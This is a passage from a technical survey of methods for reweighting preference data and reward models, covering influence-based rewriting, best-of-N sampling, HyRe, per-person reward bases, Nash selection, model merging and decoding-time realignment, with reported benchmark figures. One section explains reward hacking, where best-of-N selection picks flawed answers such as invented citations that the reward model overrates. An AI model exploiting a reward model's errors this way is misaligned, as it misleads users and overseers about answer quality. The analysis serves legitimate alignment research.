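The larger OLMo2 model also declined more questions it should have answered, and the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68% when the bottom-ranked examples were rewritten. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, rewriting the top-ranked examples raised one safety score from 79% to 88%, while doubling or deleting the selected examples left it at 78%. But the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%.

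The comparison favours rewriting in one respect, because a rewritten response is new training material that states the desired behaviour outright. The random column shows that influence scores help in deciding where to put the new material, but it does not show that reweighting old examples could have had the same effect. Preference pairs differ because each already contains an alternative answer, so flipping the label reverses the pair's effect on training without any new text.

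Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found similarly weak effects from deletion, again with demonstrations. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples, then scored the examples to find those behind seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retraining generally did no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception. They suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, which then brought them out.

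They also ran a test in which the cause was known, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC rated most responsible lowered this to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% from removing examples at random. A language model that read the examples found 97% of the risky ones, and removing the examples it selected lowered the rate to zero. Min and colleagues found the opposite ranking with GPT-4o, but a label that slightly favours length is harder to spot by reading than reckless financial advice.

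Rewriting the training examples can also fail. Removing bold type from them did not make the model use it less, although a commenter on Rosser and Lee's post reported a quick replication in which removing it from the right examples did help.

Sometimes it is better to correct how a rater judges responses than to reweight the rater's labels. Min and colleagues simulated a rater who gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Influence scores based on 432 expert-labelled pairs were enough to correct the rater's weights. Agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the resulting reward model rose by only 2.2%.

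Before choosing a remedy, a developer should read about fifty of the most suspect pairs with the labels hidden and pick the better answer in each. If the recorded labels are usually wrong, flipping them is reasonable. If they are wrong about half the time, it is safer to lower the weight of the pairs or drop them. The developer can also drop pairs with no clear winner. If both answers in a pair are bad, changing the weight or label won't make either worth imitating, so someone has to write a better answer.

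## Reweighting a reward model when answers are generated

Applying new pair weights to a reward model takes little compute, especially when only its linear head needs refitting, but it does not change the answers the language model generates. Best-of-N sampling uses the new rewards by generating N answers to each prompt and returning the one with the highest reward.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues point out in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) that, with this method, a developer has to update only the reward model when preferences change. The method also works on language models available only through a paid interface.

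Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward has no effect. Like β in training, N roughly controls how far the rewards can move the output from what the model would normally write, with a larger N allowing a larger shift. But an answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so selection can multiply its probability by at most N. If the model writes a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, at least one appears in 15% of batches of 16 and in 47% of batches of 64.

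### Three answers and a change of weights

Suppose a developer has trained one reward model on pairs in which people judged helpfulness, and another on pairs in which they judged harmlessness. The combined reward is

r(x, y) = w · r_helpful(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_harmless(x, y)

The language model has written three answers to a prompt. The last three columns give the combined reward for different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

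| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The weights 0.8/0.2 select A, 0.5/0.5 select B, and 0.2/0.8 select C. A wins when w is above 0.65, C wins when it is below 0.36, and B wins in between. The developer can change w for each request.

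Some reasonable answers never get the highest combined reward, whatever the weights. For example, an answer D that scores 0.7 on both helpfulness and harmlessness is more helpful than C and less harmful than B. Its combined reward is always 0.7, but one of the other three answers always reaches at least 0.75. A developer who wants answers like D needs a different rule, such as choosing the most helpful answer among those with a harmlessness score above 0.6.

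Weighting parts of the reward is different from weighting pairs. Training one pooled reward model with the helpfulness pairs counted four times would not generally give the same scores as the 0.8/0.2 combination. The parts may also have different scales. A reward model trained on very consistent labels tends to produce wider score gaps between answers, which gives it more influence than its weight alone would. Dividing each part's scores by their typical spread over a sample of answers corrects for this.

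### Many readings of the same pairs

Developers often don't know the right weights, and their data may not be divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) propose HyRe, which trains many reward heads on the same pairs, then uses a few labelled pairs from the intended users to set each head's weight.

Lee and colleagues attached 100 small heads to an existing reward model with 2 billion parameters and trained them once, on UltraFeedback. Each head adds the output of a small trainable network to the output of a fixed random network. The trainable network has to compensate for the random one, so the heads fit the training pairs in different ways and can score new pairs differently. Together, the heads add only 0.03% to the model's parameters.

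To adapt the model, the developer runs the labelled target pairs through it and counts the pairs that each head k ranks wrongly, L_k. The weight of the head is

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

and the reward of a new answer is the weighted average of the heads' scores. Each mistake cuts a head's weight to 37% of what it would otherwise be, before the rescaling. Suppose that after five pairs 20 heads have made no mistakes, 50 have made one and 30 have made two. The 20 faultless heads began with 20% of the total weight and now have 47%.

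Lee and colleagues also tried the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the number of mistakes. The loss did worse because it has no upper limit, so one odd label can nearly eliminate a good head. On a set of prompts that a model should refuse, ten labelled pairs raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% using the number of mistakes, but only to 62.3% using the loss.

HyRe reweights different interpretations of the old pairs, which requires a few new labels. The pairs themselves keep equal weights.

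Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in reward-model accuracy across 32 sets of target preferences. Many of these sets use simulated users, for example through invented personas or answers graded for readers at different levels of education. The gains on RewardBench were smaller. The table shows accuracy in per cent for reward models of two sizes.

| Version | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
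|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 labelled pair per dataset | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 pairs per dataset | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 pairs per dataset | 89.7 | 95.0 |

Adding the heads made the smaller model worse, and it needed five labelled pairs per dataset to return to its original performance. Lee and colleagues say their results beat the best existing reward models of the same size. But those models had seen no labelled examples from the test datasets, whereas Lee and colleagues used ten pairs per dataset, or more than 200 labels in all.

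### Against a fine-tuned reward model

Lee and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which they also fine-tuned the reward model on each kind of pair. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

| Reward model | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| HyRe adapted to helpful pairs | 68.4 | 51.2 |
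| HyRe adapted to harmless pairs | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on helpful pairs | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless pairs | 32.1 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at its target task. On harmless pairs, it gained 21 points over the original model, while HyRe gained 5.5. On helpful pairs, HyRe gained only 0.4 points. But fine-tuning on one kind of pair pushed accuracy on the other kind far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the two sets of labels often reward opposite things. HyRe lowered accuracy on the other kind much less, mainly because it changed the model much less.

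With plenty of target data, fine-tuning works better than HyRe, which can only choose among averages of existing heads. If every label ruled out half of the remaining heads, seven labels would identify one head out of 100. Real labels are less informative, but additional ones still stop helping early. Even when Lee and colleagues used the test set to find the best possible weights, the smaller model reached only 93.1% on RewardBench. Fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters, so it overfits when there are only a few labels, but it can learn distinctions that none of the heads makes. In a test on medical images, HyRe did better with four or eight labelled examples, and fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew towards 32.

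*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that combining fixed reward functions limits accuracy. It compares two ways of adapting a small reward model to one user's past choices. MRM, an existing method, adjusts the user's weights on a few shared reward functions. The paper's new method changes some of the reward model's internal parameters. For each past choice, it adds a term that raises the reward of answers resembling the chosen one and lowers the reward of answers resembling the rejected one. It computes the change directly from a formula, so it needs no training loop for each user. The new method predicted 75.4% of choices correctly on the UF-P-2 benchmark, against 69.6% for MRM. On two other benchmarks, the scores were 64.0% against 59.4% and 61.3% against 58.2%. The methods also differ in other ways, and the users were again simulated, so the gap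 doesn't show exactly how much accuracy is lost by keeping the reward functions fixed.

### When more answers make the result worse

These figures measure whether a reward model ranks two given answers correctly, not whether users get better answers. Lee and colleagues ran one test of answer quality, in which the reward model chose among several machine-written summaries that people had already rated. A random choice wins 50% of comparisons by definition. Choosing with equal weights on the heads won 61.4%, and HyRe with 16 labelled examples won 63.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the reward model to choose, even with equal weights, and reweighting added 2.1 percentage points. With a single labelled example, HyRe did slightly worse than equal weights.

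A reward model can also score well on pairs and still choose badly. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence, such as a confident but invented citation. A random pair of answers contains a flawed one only 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by 2 points at most. In best-of-N sampling the flawed answer wins whenever it appears:

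| N | Chance that a flawed answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 128 | 72% |

The benefit of a larger N grows much more slowly. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 answers is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. At some point the extra flawed winners lower quality more than the better candidates raise it. The selected answer's reward then keeps rising with N while its real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

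Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers got worse once N exceeded 16. A quarter of the labels were noisy, about the level of disagreement among real annotators. In their own test, with little training data for the reward model, the decline began above 32. Very unequal pair weights also reduce the effective sample size, so an N that was safe before reweighting may be too large afterward. The developer should choose N again, with people or an independent judge evaluating the answers instead of the reward model that selects them.

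Reducing N is the simplest remedy, but it gives up some of the benefit. Jinnai and colleagues instead add a bonus for being typical. Their method picks the answer with the highest value of

R(x, y) + β · (1/N) · Σ_y′ U(y, y′)

where U(y, y′) is the similarity in meaning between answer y and each of the N answers. An unusual answer with a reward of 3.0 and an average similarity of 0.3 loses to a typical one with a reward of 2.6 and a similarity of 0.8 if β is 1, because 3.3 is less than 3.4. Setting β to zero gives ordinary best-of-N sampling. They report better results than ordinary best-of-N in a wide range of settings on two datasets. A penalty based on the probability of the text, like the one used in training, mostly failed to help, perhaps because two sentences with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

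*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) mentions two newer remedies. One, from 2025, penalises the squared change in an answer's probability, which discourages large departures from the reference model. The other, from 2026, scores each answer by a cautious lower estimate of its reward, so an answer whose reward is uncertain needs a higher predicted reward to rank above the others. None of these methods can detect the reward model's errors on typical answers when its estimated uncertainty is low.

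### A weight vector for each person

The weights in the A, B and C example could also belong to different people. Several recent methods learn a small set of shared reward functions, called reward bases, and describe each annotator by a list of weights on them:

R_n(x, y) = Σ_k w_{n,k} · v_k(x, y)

Here v_k is the k-th basis and w_{n,k} is the weight that annotator n gives it. Learning the bases takes many preference pairs with a record of who labelled each one. After that, adding a person only requires fitting a few weights by logistic regression on that person's labels, just as one would refit a linear reward head. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

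Freedman uses these weights to keep a system up to date as a society's values change. The language model writes varied answers. A "jury" of personal reward models, each representing one annotator, ranks them, and a voting rule picks a single winner from the rankings. Later, new participants label a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits their weights over the same bases, adds the resulting reward models to the jury and drops the oldest members. Neither the language model nor the bases need further training.

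Freedman tested the procedure only in simulation. The bases were six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and each answer had a fixed score on each one. Freedman chose typical weights by hand for annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, then drew each simulated person's weights from around those values. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. Juries of 30 then chose answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

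Juries from a single century elected the same answer under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. On gender equality, for example, a mixed jury usually elected one answer under rules based on first choices and another under rules based on whole rankings. Choosing a voting rule is therefore another way to decide whose preferences count, and the choice matters most when people disagree.

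The simulation shows that the fitting works when people's values are combinations of the known bases, but not that bases learned from current preference pairs could express future values. Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can lag behind the population. If values move by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last ω periods, out-of-date members add an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or 2δ for a five-period jury. But the proof represents values only in terms of the fixed bases, so a new concern that none of them captures wouldn't count as an error. Freedman suggests that a varied jury would be harder to fool than one reward model, which is plausible if the members' errors differ, but members who share the same bases may also miss the same things.

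### For and against averaging people's rewards

The obvious way to combine different people's rewards is to average them, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for doing so. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a sensible way of combining rewards should not depend on a constant added to all of one person's rewards.

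Suppose one person gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks the answer whose lowest reward is highest, so the two answers tie. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards makes the first answer win, and adding 5 to both of the first person's instead makes the second answer win, although nobody's preferences have changed. The answers' average rewards stay tied in every case. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards (plus a constant) avoid this problem. Equal weights are the natural choice, though the researchers add that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and that this is a social question rather than a technical one.

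Ordinary preference training does not produce this average. With enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of annotators. The first strongly prefers long summaries (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), the second strongly prefers short ones (4, against 1 for medium and 0 for long), and the third mildly prefers medium ones (1, against 0 for the others). The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But annotators prefer medium summaries in 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks them first.

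The Borda count also depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset, which pair weights can effectively change. In another example, two groups of equal size rate three answers. One group gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. If the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from ranking the second answer highest to ranking the first highest. Doubling the weight of pairs that contain the third answer would have much the same effect. A developer who raises the weight of some pairs to improve coverage of one subject can therefore accidentally change the order of other answers. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 20% of them.

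Developers cannot learn the average from anonymous preference pairs. A 60 to 40 split may mean that 60 people care slightly and 40 care a great deal, or the reverse. To tell these cases apart, developers need to know at least which labels came from the same person.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue against using a single reward model. If 60 of 100 people prefer the long answer, best-of-N sampling with one reward model picks the long one every time, and the other 40 never get the answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues train several reward models and weight them so that the total weight of the models preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. In the 60/40 case, two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the votes exactly, while a single model that always favours the long answer has a squared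 error of 0.4², or 0.16.

Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train each new model on the remaining mismatch between the votes and the current set, then recalculate all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares of unseen pairs better than any single model that always picks one side. Improvement slowed after about six models. The comparison favors the set a little, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60% share. It fails to represent the minority only when a system always chooses the higher-scoring answer. The study measured agreement with votes, not the quality of the answers users would receive.

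The two positions suit different products. If everyone must get the same answer, as with a public notice, some form of averaging is hard to avoid. If answers may differ, the system can let users choose a reward model or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Halpern and colleagues' method works without knowing who cast each vote, but it needs several votes on each pair. Neither approach works with datasets that keep only the majority label, so developers should store the individual votes and an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

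### Selection without a single score

Majority preferences can be circular even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank answers P, Q and R in the orders PQR, QRP and RPQ. Two of the three prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. No reward function can represent these majorities, because it would have to score P above Q, Q above R and R above P.

Hosseini and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. For each prompt, their method generates N answers, compares every pair and finds a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. In the circular case, the mixture gives each answer a probability of one third. If one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of one. With 64 answers, the method needs 2,016 comparisons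 per prompt, which adds to the computation needed to respond.

They propose two ways to find the mixture. Best-of-Nash solves for it exactly. Nash Mirror Descent starts with equal probabilities, calculates how often each answer beats the current mixture, and multiplies that answer's probability by exp(win rate/β). It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, repeats this many times, and averages the probabilities across rounds. The table shows win rates against reference answers for N = 64, with another language model as judge and draws counted as half a win.

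| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both methods came close to a version of the same model fine-tuned with DPO, but that version was trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, not on the summaries. Hosseini and colleagues left it out of the tests on those two datasets because they considered the comparison unfair to their own methods.

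Fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter model towards the same kind of equilibrium on HelpSteer2 raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while the two selection methods reached 50.5% and 52.0% with the untuned model. This is stronger evidence that selection can compete with training, but it covers only one small model and one training set-up. The fine-tuned model also wrote one answer per prompt, while the selection methods chose from 64.

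The equilibrium itself contributed little. Hosseini and colleagues tried the same preference model with a simpler rule that returns the answer with the highest average win rate. It came within 1 point of Best-of-Nash on two datasets and within about 3 on UltraFeedback, and with only 100 prompts per dataset, such differences could be chance. In 74% of the batches they examined, the simpler rule's choice beat every other candidate, so both rules returned the same answer. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, ordinary best-of-N sampling with a Bradley–Terry reward model raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and Best-of-Nash raised it to 68%. None of these experiments changed any pair weights, so they support selection without retraining but do not test whether reweighting helps.

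The paper's proofs offer little reassurance in practice because they require N to be larger than one divided by the probability of the least likely answer, which is an astronomical number for whole texts. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that no selection rule can recover a good answer that the language model almost never writes. A developer can check for this problem by reading all the candidates for a few dozen prompts before adjusting any weights. If the best of 64 answers is still poor, the developer has to change the language model itself.

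## Combining models trained on separate parts of the data

Model merging changes the language model itself, but doesn't require a new run each time the weights change. The developer splits the preference pairs into parts, trains one model on each part from the same starting point, and combines the parameters:

θ = θ_base + Σ_k α_k (θ_k − θ_base)

θ_base denotes the starting model's parameters, θ_k those of the model trained on part k, and α_k the merging coefficient for that part. If the coefficients sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the trained models. The approach goes back to rewarded soups, a 2023 method that averages models fine-tuned on different rewards to get different trade-offs between those rewards.

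If all the runs are equally long, α_k should be part k's share of the total weight. In the earlier example with 900 general pairs at weight 1 and 100 medical pairs at weight 9, each part has half the total weight, so both coefficients are 0.5. Lowering the medical weight to 3 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, and the developer only has to average the parameters again.

If each model instead makes one pass over its own part, models trained on larger parts take more steps and change more. The coefficient then acts as the pair weight, and setting every coefficient to 1 approximates one pass over the whole pool. Giving five such models a coefficient of 0.2 each would keep only a fifth of each model's change, so the preference training would be much weaker than training on the whole pool.

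In both cases a coefficient applies to a whole part. Merging cannot reduce the weight of one suspect pair within it.

### Why averaging parameters can imitate mixing data

*MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares merging models trained on separate parts of the data with training one model on the mixture, by expanding each training run around its starting point. To first order, a run moves the parameters by the gradient times the learning rate times the number of steps. The gradient of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts' gradients, so merging and mixing give the same result at this order. They differ from the second order onward because, in a mixed run, training on each part changes the parameters at which the other parts' gradients are computed.

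For two parts with shares α and 1 − α, subtracting one expansion from the other gives

θ_merged − θ_mixed ≈ (s²/2) · α(1 − α) · (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

where s is the learning rate times the number of steps, and g and H are each part's gradient and Hessian at the start. The error grows with the square of the run's length. Other things being equal, it is largest for an even split. It disappears at this order if the two parts have the same gradient or the same curvature, although higher-order errors can remain.

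In the example with 60 labels for a long answer and 40 for a short one, suppose one model trains only on the 60 and another only on the 40. The labels in each set all agree, so each model's reward gap d keeps growing in longer runs. The table compares a merge of the two models, with coefficients 0.6 and 0.4, to a single run on all 100 labels.

| Training time t | Gap from the 60 labels | Gap from the 40 labels | Merged gap | Gap from training on all 100 |
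|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.18 | −2.18 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 4.57 | −4.57 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | −9.21 | 1.84 | 0.41 |

At t = 1, the merge is almost exact. It also works for new weights. A weight of 3 on the dissenters changes the coefficients to 1/3 and 2/3 and gives a gap of −0.15, the same as a weighted run of that length. By t = 100, the merged model predicts that 71% of people prefer the long answer, although the labels show 60%. This happens because each separate run lacks the opposing labels that limit how far the model moves in a mixed run. Merging is therefore least reliable after long training on parts of the data that disagree, which are often the parts a developer most wants to reweight.

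### How well merged models predict real mixtures

The most direct tests used ordinary training text rather than preference pairs. Wang and colleagues studied mid-training, a stage in which developers add carefully chosen text to sharpen particular skills. They trained separate models on mathematics, code, instruction data and web text, using at most 5 billion tokens per model, and merged them in different proportions. They then ran full training on 12 mixtures and compared the resulting ranking with the one predicted from the merged models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 overall, ranging from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge.

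The merged models predicted the order of the mixtures better than the mixtures' exact scores. In a separate test with only mathematics and code, the merged and trained models followed similar curves with a steady offset between them. The mixture chosen by merging led to an average benchmark score of 58.4, compared with 57.9 for one that the company's data team had tuned by hand. Wang and colleagues calculated that the search took 20 billion training tokens instead of 2 trillion. They still had to train the final model on the chosen mixture, so merging replaced only the trial runs.

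Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, ran a larger test of merging for the late stages of pre-training. They trained seven component models with 1.7 billion parameters each, then compared merged models with 96 models trained on real mixtures. With 30 billion tokens per component, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.81 over general, coding and mathematics tests. Small trial runs needed more than six times as many tokens to do as well. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation fell to 0.59 overall and to zero on general tests. Merging was good at rejecting poor mixtures but much less useful for choosing between good ones, and the trial runs had the same weakness.

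Li and colleagues also measured how the approximation fails. They merged a mathematics model with a coding model, and trained other models directly on data mixed in the same proportions. The table gives scores on coding tests.

| Share of code | Merged, 2 billion tokens | Mixed data, 2 billion tokens | Merged, 50 billion tokens | Mixed data, 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.4 | 21.6 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
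| 60% | 20.1 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.1 |
| 40% | 17.8 | 18.2 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| 20% | 15.9 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 27.4 |

After the short runs, the parameters had changed by about 3% by the paper's measure, and the merged models came close to the trained ones. After the long runs, the parameters had changed by about 10%, and the merged model with 20% code scored about half as high as the trained one. In a long run, a model can learn most of the coding skill from a fifth of the data, but it keeps much less of that skill when merging scales the parameter change down to a fifth. So when a skill declines steeply as its coefficient falls, training on the mixture might still have preserved it.

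Preference training usually changes the parameters less. Li and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.0003, while the main preference study below trained for a single epoch at rates 600 to 1,000 times lower. This makes merging more promising for models trained on preference pairs, but a developer should still measure how much the parameters change.

### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

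In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging models with mixing data, using real preference pairs. They took ten datasets, labelled mostly by GPT-4 Turbo, and sorted them into five parts by what the labels judged: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained a separate model on each part with DPO and tested a dozen ways of merging the five models. They did this once starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and once from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

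The baselines were three methods of training on the pooled data. One chose each dataset's proportion by rule of thumb, another selected preference pairs with a reward model, and the third, Hummer, selected pairs to limit conflict between the datasets. Unlike AutoMixAlign, none of them adapted the task weights during training.

The strongest merging method was RESM, which the paper introduces. It splits each model's change in each layer into separate directions, keeps the strongest ones, and adjusts them to reduce the overlap between models. The table compares RESM with the best data mixture and with plain averaging. SALAD-Bench measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Higher scores are better on both. The last column averages the relative gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

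| Model and method | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Llama, best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama, plain averaging | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% |
| Llama, RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
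| Mistral, best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Mistral, plain averaging | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

The plain-averaging rows show the better of two versions. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging can outperform data mixing. RESM's results support this, with the highest average gain on both models, but plain averaging's do not, because it falls slightly short of the best data mixture on both. Plain averaging does beat the rule-of-thumb mixture on Llama (9.6% against 3.9%).

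On Llama, RESM's lead comes mostly from OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Yang and colleagues average that score with SALAD-Bench and call the result harmlessness, so a model that stops refusing harmless requests appears much more harmless. Fewer wrongful refusals are a real benefit, but one separate from harmlessness. RESM's score on SALAD-Bench fell slightly. If harmlessness meant only the SALAD-Bench score, RESM's lead over the best mixture would shrink from 4.8 percentage points to 0.4.

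The data mixture also still scored higher on helpfulness for Llama, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and on honesty for Mistral. The honesty test has 500 prompts, so its scores have a standard error of about 2 points, and most of the differences in honesty scores could be due to chance.

RESM also gives the developer less control over the mixture. It calculates each model's weight in each layer from the size of its largest parameter changes, not from how much the developer wants each part of the data to count. A developer who wants to raise the weight of honesty from 20% to 40% needs plain averaging or a similar method with adjustable coefficients. Plain averaging also predicted the effect of a mixture best among the six merging methods that Li and colleagues compared, though the differences were small.

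The scores also allow a rough test of whether merging is linear, meaning that a merged model's score equals the mean score of the models combined. For Mistral, the five separate models have a mean honesty score of 59.3, and the model made by averaging them equally scores 60.6. On OR-Bench, the mean is 74.9 and the merged model scores 72.9. For Llama, the merged model scores about 3 points above the mean on both tests. These results are fairly close to linear, but they don't show that training on the data in the same proportions would give the same scores, because the study doesn't compare each merged model with one trained on the matching mixture.

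Merging has a practical advantage when data arrive in stages, because the order of the data doesn't matter and each new part would need only one more training run. Yang and colleagues gained 12.2% by training Llama on three parts in sequence. When they instead trained a separate model on each part from the same starting point and merged the three, they gained 14.6% with RESM and 10.0% with plain averaging.

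### One weight for the whole preference set

A developer with a single preference-trained model can still change how much the preference set as a whole counts relative to the reference model. Multiplying every pair weight by the same number would not do this, because the shared factor cancels out of the best reward gap.

Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu and colleagues introduced at the start, follows from the exact solution of the penalised objective. That solution is π_aligned ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), so the ratio π_aligned/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Training with penalty β/λ instead of β would raise this factor to the power λ. Substituting the ratio for the unknown reward gives

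π_λ ∝ π_ref · (π_aligned/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π_aligned^λ

Suppose there are two possible answers, and preference training raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.5. Its odds rise from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 2, so the odds become 1/2 and the probability 0.33. With λ = 2, the factor is 16, so the odds become 4 and the probability 0.8. The formula gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1.

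The formula requires summing the probabilities of whole answers over every possible text, which is infeasible. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it one token at a time. They combine the two models' scores for each possible next token as λ · aligned + (1 − λ) · reference, then turn the combined scores into probabilities.

Adjusting each token separately is an approximation because it doesn't account for what may follow. Suppose an answer starts with A or B, and both models give each start a probability of 50%. After A, the reference model continues well 50% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. After B, the two models agree. At λ = 2, the good answer starting with A has a probability of 61% under the exact formula. Under the token-by-token version it has 49%, because the models agree on the first token, which leaves the probability of A at 50%.

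The approximation worked well in Liu and colleagues' tests with reinforcement learning. They trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, realigned it using values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and retrained a model at each corresponding penalty. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong. In other tests, large values of λ made the text incoherent. Liu and colleagues suggest using λ to find a promising penalty and then retraining with that penalty, which avoids running two models for every answer.

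The same reasoning extends to several parts of the data. If the developer trains one model per part with the same β, adding their rewards with weights λ_k gives

π ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σλ_k) · Π_k π_k^(λ_k)

This avoids averaging parameters but requires running every model for each answer. As with combined reward models, the result generally differs from what training on the reweighted pool would produce.

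### Later versions and a mismatch with DPO

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to avoid keeping two full models. The first trains the reference model to imitate the combined predictions for a chosen λ. After this short training run, a single model gives the answers. They applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. After 200 steps at λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 38% for the further-trained version, and wrote slightly shorter solutions. At λ = 10 it solved only 30%.

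The second method adds a copy of the model's bottom layer and trains only that copy. Each prompt passes through the model twice, with and without the new layer, and λ combines the two predictions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 50 minutes instead of 3 hours 35 minutes. This requires storing only one set of the main parameters, but most of the computation for each answer still happens twice. The table shows win rates (%) on Arena-Hard after DPO on UltraFeedback.

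| Model | Ordinary DPO | Two models, λ = 2 | Added layer, λ = 1 | Added layer, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.6 | 19.8 | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 26.2 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 |
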